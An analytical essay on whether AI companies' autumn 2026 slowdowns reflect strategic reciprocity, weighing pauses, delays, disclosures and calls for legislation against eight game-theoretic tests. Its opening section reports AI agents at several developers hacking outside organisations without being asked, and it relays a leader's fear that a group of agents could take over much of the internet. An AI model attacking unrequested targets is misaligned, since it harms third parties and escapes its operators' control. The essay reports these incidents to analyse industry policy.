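In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed work on their strongest models, and leaders at Google and SpaceXAI publicly agreed that the industry should slow down. This is probably the closest any episode has come to the restraint that the repeated-game argument predicts. But Anthropic and OpenAI also had reasons to slow down that had little to do with their rivals, so the order of events matters in judging whether the episode supports the argument.

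### From the July incidents to the White House accord

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic reported that Claude had hacked three unnamed organisations. Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a security test, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. On 18 September Google disclosed that Gemini had hacked three companies in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists incidents at all five American frontier developers except SpaceXAI.

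In the last days of July, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace AI development, according to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reported that within a day the letter had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of both OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter did not ask for an immediate slowdown, but some signatories wanted more than the ability to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race," as quoted in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

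In his first essay on pacing, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a large group of agents could attack targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, just as badly behaved, could take over much of the internet. He wanted every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. Under his proposal, companies would take enough time to make their models safe, without halting training, and outside evaluators would confirm it. This might gain the industry a year or two.

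Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, also supported the idea. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, objected to a joint slowdown but left open the possibility of a company slowing down alone. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reported on 16 September that he said each company was responsible for the safety of its own technology. Ten days later, he repeated that companies could pause over safety concerns and argued that demand would push them to make their products safe, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

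OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models later that month. The American news site TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of security incidents, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). In one incident, an agent had reached a public chatbot during a training task. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns.

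The next day Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Meta signed less than two weeks after rejecting a coordinated slowdown, so signing the accord is not evidence that a company agreed to slow down.

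### The statements of 30 November

Two months passed before either Anthropic or OpenAI published anything more specific. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a language model, when the model learns from a huge amount of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no incident had caused the delay and he would extend it if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January.

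Anthropic used the time to move engineers from capability work to security and safety. UA.News reported that dozens had already moved, more than 100 others were moving, and the company had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledged that they would make up for some of the lost time.

He also introduced a 14-day hold that begins when Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the hold, Anthropic will not use the model for research on making later models more capable, although safety research can go ahead. The hold delays capabilities research by less than 14 days because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research 20% faster, 14 days with the old model produce as much as 11.7 days with the new one, so Anthropic loses about 2.3 days. If the new model doubled the speed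 of research, Anthropic would lose seven days.

A few hours after Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a memo proposing limits on how far AI should surpass people, which companies could raise as safety methods improved. Before passing each capability threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. They wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control over the future (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already presented the main idea on 22 November, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, so the memo can't have been entirely a reply to Amodei's essay.

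### What they released in the meantime

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The dates come from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the delay. Anthropic had paused the general release of some of its newer advanced models, but it still took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in mid-November with the models it did release.

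Google moved faster. In September, The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported that Google had fallen behind Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) then presented three new models, Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen, as its main news for the month.

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also released major models faster, at about two a week in the six weeks to 18 November, compared with 0.8 a week earlier in the year. Companies finished training many of the autumn's models months earlier, so the faster pace does not prove that the slowdown was empty. Any effect of Anthropic's delay on what customers can buy should appear in 2027.

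The better measure is how fast the companies develop new models internally. Weeks before the announcement, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. If Anthropic lost six weeks of work but kept up the doubled speed for the other 46 weeks of a year, it would make about 1.8 times as much progress as in a full year at the old speed.

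### The eight tests

A table makes it easier to see where the argument holds in this episode, though it can't show how much weight each test deserves.

| Test | Evidence from the episode | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Investors put a very high value on Anthropic's future profits, but its chief executive thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors | Unclear |
| Number of firms | Two of the five American developers announced delays and Meta rejected joint action | Not met |
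| Shared danger | Leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta described a danger to everyone, but not all of them wanted a joint response | Unclear |
| Visibility | OpenAI does not know its rivals' standards, and nobody outside Anthropic can check its training dates | Not met |
| Reputation | Anthropic's shares rose on the day of its announcement, for reasons nobody can separate | Unclear |
| Decisive win | Rivals still overtake each other, but AI is speeding up AI research | Unclear |
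| Entry | A six-week delay is shorter than the usual lag of the closest followers | Met for a short delay only |
| Law | Each company delayed its own models, which is lawful if they did not agree to it | Met for separate delays only |

**Patience.** Investors valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion in late November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That valuation makes sense only if the company earns large profits for many years, and managers who expect those profits have a lot to lose if cooperation breaks down. But they also expect AI to transform their industry soon, so they may not count on facing the same rivals in the same way for long.

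**Number of firms.** Anthropic and OpenAI are few enough to watch each other, but two companies cannot hold back the most advanced model if a third is close behind. Anthropic had only just overtaken Google when it announced its delay, so six weeks could be enough for Google to retake the lead. Google supported pacing in September, but finanzen.at's *Anthropic-Aktie steigt* (2026) reported that the industry had taken no publicly known concrete steps by 30 November. That overlooks OpenAI's September pause but seems right about Google and SpaceXAI.

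**Shared danger.** Alexandr Wang, who heads Meta's AI work, warned on 22 November that AI might start improving itself faster than people could follow, and asked companies to put safety research ahead of racing, according to Kiến Thức's *Giám đốc AI Meta cảnh báo siêu trí tuệ*. Meta had rejected a coordinated slowdown two months earlier. Perhaps Wang and Zuckerberg disagree, or both think Meta can handle the danger on its own. In Conitzer's terms, it matters whether Meta believes that its caution makes the world safer when its rivals race, and neither man's remarks make that clear.

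**Visibility.** Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This is unusually direct evidence against the premise that companies can see one another's restraint, because OpenAI has plenty of staff and money to find out. OpenAI was arguing for shared standards and so had an interest in saying this, but few of its critics would dispute it.

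Anthropic's delay is also hard to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining starts. The best check available is the prospectus for Anthropic's share listing, filed on 26 October, in which the company disclosed that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, even Tech Trenches believes that the company moved something. Rivals could therefore have learned of the delay five weeks before the essay, and securities law made the information more believable, which is another case of the state adding credibility to a promise.

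OpenAI's remedy is to measure perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model on average gives the correct next piece a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity is 20, and a better model might score 10. OpenAI has published its scores over time, and Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common one. However, the score depends on which text a company uses and how its model cuts that text into pieces. Pachocki admitted that scores are hard to compare between companies, and outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code. An evaluator could solve part of this by testing every company's models on the same secret text.

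Perplexity also misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, as Pachocki acknowledged. Under a limit based on perplexity alone, a company could keep improving its models through those techniques without changing its score. OpenAI wants to use the measure alongside other evaluations, which would help, but each extra test gives the companies more to disagree about.

**Decisive win.** Amodei does not think AI can build its own successor yet, but he says it may be able to in the near future. That would be close to the situation in which reciprocity fails. The 14-day hold applies to AI building its successor, so it at least addresses the right risk.

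**Reputation.** Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, but the announcement of the delay may not have caused the rise. The index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy, and investors had already been able to read about the delay in the prospectus. It is fair to conclude that the market did not punish the delay, but not that it rewarded restraint.

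The slowdown looks better on **entry and law**, mainly because the companies tried so little. An open-weight model four months behind cannot catch up during a six-week delay, though it could during a year-long one. The class action over the September endorsements is still undecided, but neither company has announced a pact that would be hard to defend.

### Was it reciprocity?

The table covers whether the companies were able to restrain one another, not whether they did. A company might have slowed down because a rival did, because it had accidents of its own, because it wanted a law passed, or because it wanted to impress investors. More than one of these reasons can apply, and an announcement of a delay looks much the same under all of them, but different reasons should lead to different events afterward.

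| Motive | What should lengthen or shorten the delay | What fits it so far |
|---|---|---|
| A reply to rivals | Rivals' delays and releases | Altman matched Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators |
| Own incidents | Progress in fixing the failures | OpenAI paused after a series of security incidents |
| A bid for regulation | The progress of a bill | Amodei linked the delay to his proposals for legislation |
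| A message to investors | Share sales, earnings dates and share prices | Anthropic published the essay 11 days after its listing |

OpenAI's slowdown is the easier of the two to explain, because its own problems gave it good reason to stop regardless of what its rivals were doing. It stopped training after incidents in its own systems, and Brockman said it had paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

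Anthropic denies that an incident prompted its delay. Its promise does not depend on rivals, and the delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied with its own safety work. In June the company raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause, and Tech Trenches describes its first slowdown pledge as applying only if every rival did the same. The November version dropped that condition.

This is weaker evidence against reciprocity than it first appears, because tit for tat also begins with an unconditional move. A company using it reveals its strategy only in its second move, so January matters more than November. If Google and SpaceXAI have released stronger models by then and Anthropic starts pretraining on schedule with little progress on safety, that would look like a response to its rivals. If Anthropic extends the delay while they keep advancing, it is probably acting on its own view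 of the danger.

Anthropic says that one of its motives is wanting a law, and Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of its belief in the principles he wants Congress to adopt. Critics suspect a less admirable motive. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company would revise them if they got in its way, and that a truly worried chief executive would have delayed the share listing. UA.News adds that a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked in October, and that one of the company's lobbyists then promised to revise it.

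Others who have followed the company doubt that the worry is a tactic. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) examined the same accusation a year earlier and concluded that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it". The economist Alex Tabarrok says that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, whereas this argument is public. Neither observation rules out a mixture of sincere worry and commercial interest. Which motive is stronger may not matter much in practice, because a sincere company and a calculating one would both prefer rules that suit them.

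The prospectus is only weak evidence against the investor motive. It presented the delay as a risk, warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. But the law requires companies to disclose such risks, so the warning is a poor guide to how the managers hoped investors would react to the essay.

Timing alone is not enough to identify reciprocity, because companies can learn about their own systems from an accident at a rival. Amodei's September essay is partly a reaction to OpenAI's accident. If Anthropic then slowed down because it had learned the danger was greater than it had thought, its delay would follow OpenAI's just as a reciprocal delay would. To distinguish reciprocity from learning, an observer would need a case in which a rival slowed down without revealing any new danger, for example because it ran short of computing power and presented the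 delay as caution.

Even one clear case would be only weak evidence that a company delays in response to its rivals. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a company responds this way. Suppose also that such a company would delay something within two months of a rival's delay 75% of the time, and that any other company would do so by coincidence 25% of the time. One delay that follows a rival's should then raise the observer's estimate from 20% to 43%, and three in a row should raise it to 87%. One failure to follow should lower it from 20% to about 8%. The autumn of 2026 offers one possible case, Anthropic's delay after OpenAI's pause, and Anthropic gave other reasons for it.

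Retaliation is even harder to recognise, because a company punishes a rival for racing by racing itself. When Anthropic overtook Google's new model in November, it might have been responding to a broken truce or doing what it would have done anyway. An observer would learn more if a company dropped an announced restriction, such as the 14-day hold, soon after a rival's release and gave that release as its reason. If nobody reacts when a company breaks a promise, that would be some evidence that there was no truce to enforce.

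The best evidence of reciprocity would be dated internal records, such as minutes showing that managers discussed a rival's pause before deciding whether to pause themselves. Such minutes could settle a question that outsiders can't settle from press statements. Embedded evaluators might see these records, though they have not been asked to look for them, and the class action could make some public. But the same records might also help the plaintiffs prove an agreement, so managers have a reason not to create them.

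### Why the leaders ask for law

Amodei now thinks that legislation is the only way to get all the companies to comply. He wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an official body to review models before launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Altman and Brockman trust the companies more and propose shared standards, but they do not explain who would verify compliance, what would happen to a company that broke the rules, or what governments should do.

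A company may ask for a law without thinking its rivals are dishonest. In the weakest-link example, a company should hold back only if it is at least 50% sure that all four of its rivals will. Suppose it is 95% sure of one rival and 80% sure of each of the other three. The chance that all four hold back is then only about 49%. Anthropic could trust OpenAI almost completely and still want a law because of Meta, which has said openly that it will decide for itself.

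OpenAI describes a different problem. It cannot tell whether its rivals' standards are comparable, so it may have no strong opinion about their honesty. Better monitoring could solve this problem without a statute if the companies let the monitors in. Companies that trusted one another's word would not need anyone to verify that a slowdown is happening, or need every company to follow the same rules at the same time. Fortune (2026), reporting on the employees' letter in July, described both as requirements.

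The request for a law is some evidence that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, which had been in doubt. A company that preferred a race would not want rules that slowed everybody down. But a company risks little by requesting a law that the government is unlikely to pass. President Trump rejects a pause, citing competition with China, and plays down the need for further safeguards. Amodei himself calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz asks whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to one that some rivals would ignore.

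Anthropic's numbers are a rough guide to how much it will slow down without its rivals. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. If a new model makes research 20% faster, the longer wait would set a company back 10 to 15 days of progress instead of 2.3. Amodei calls Anthropic's current wait an experiment and says the company may extend it over time. If the wait reaches 60 days before any law or rival requires it, Anthropic will have shown that it can slow down much more on its own than it does now.
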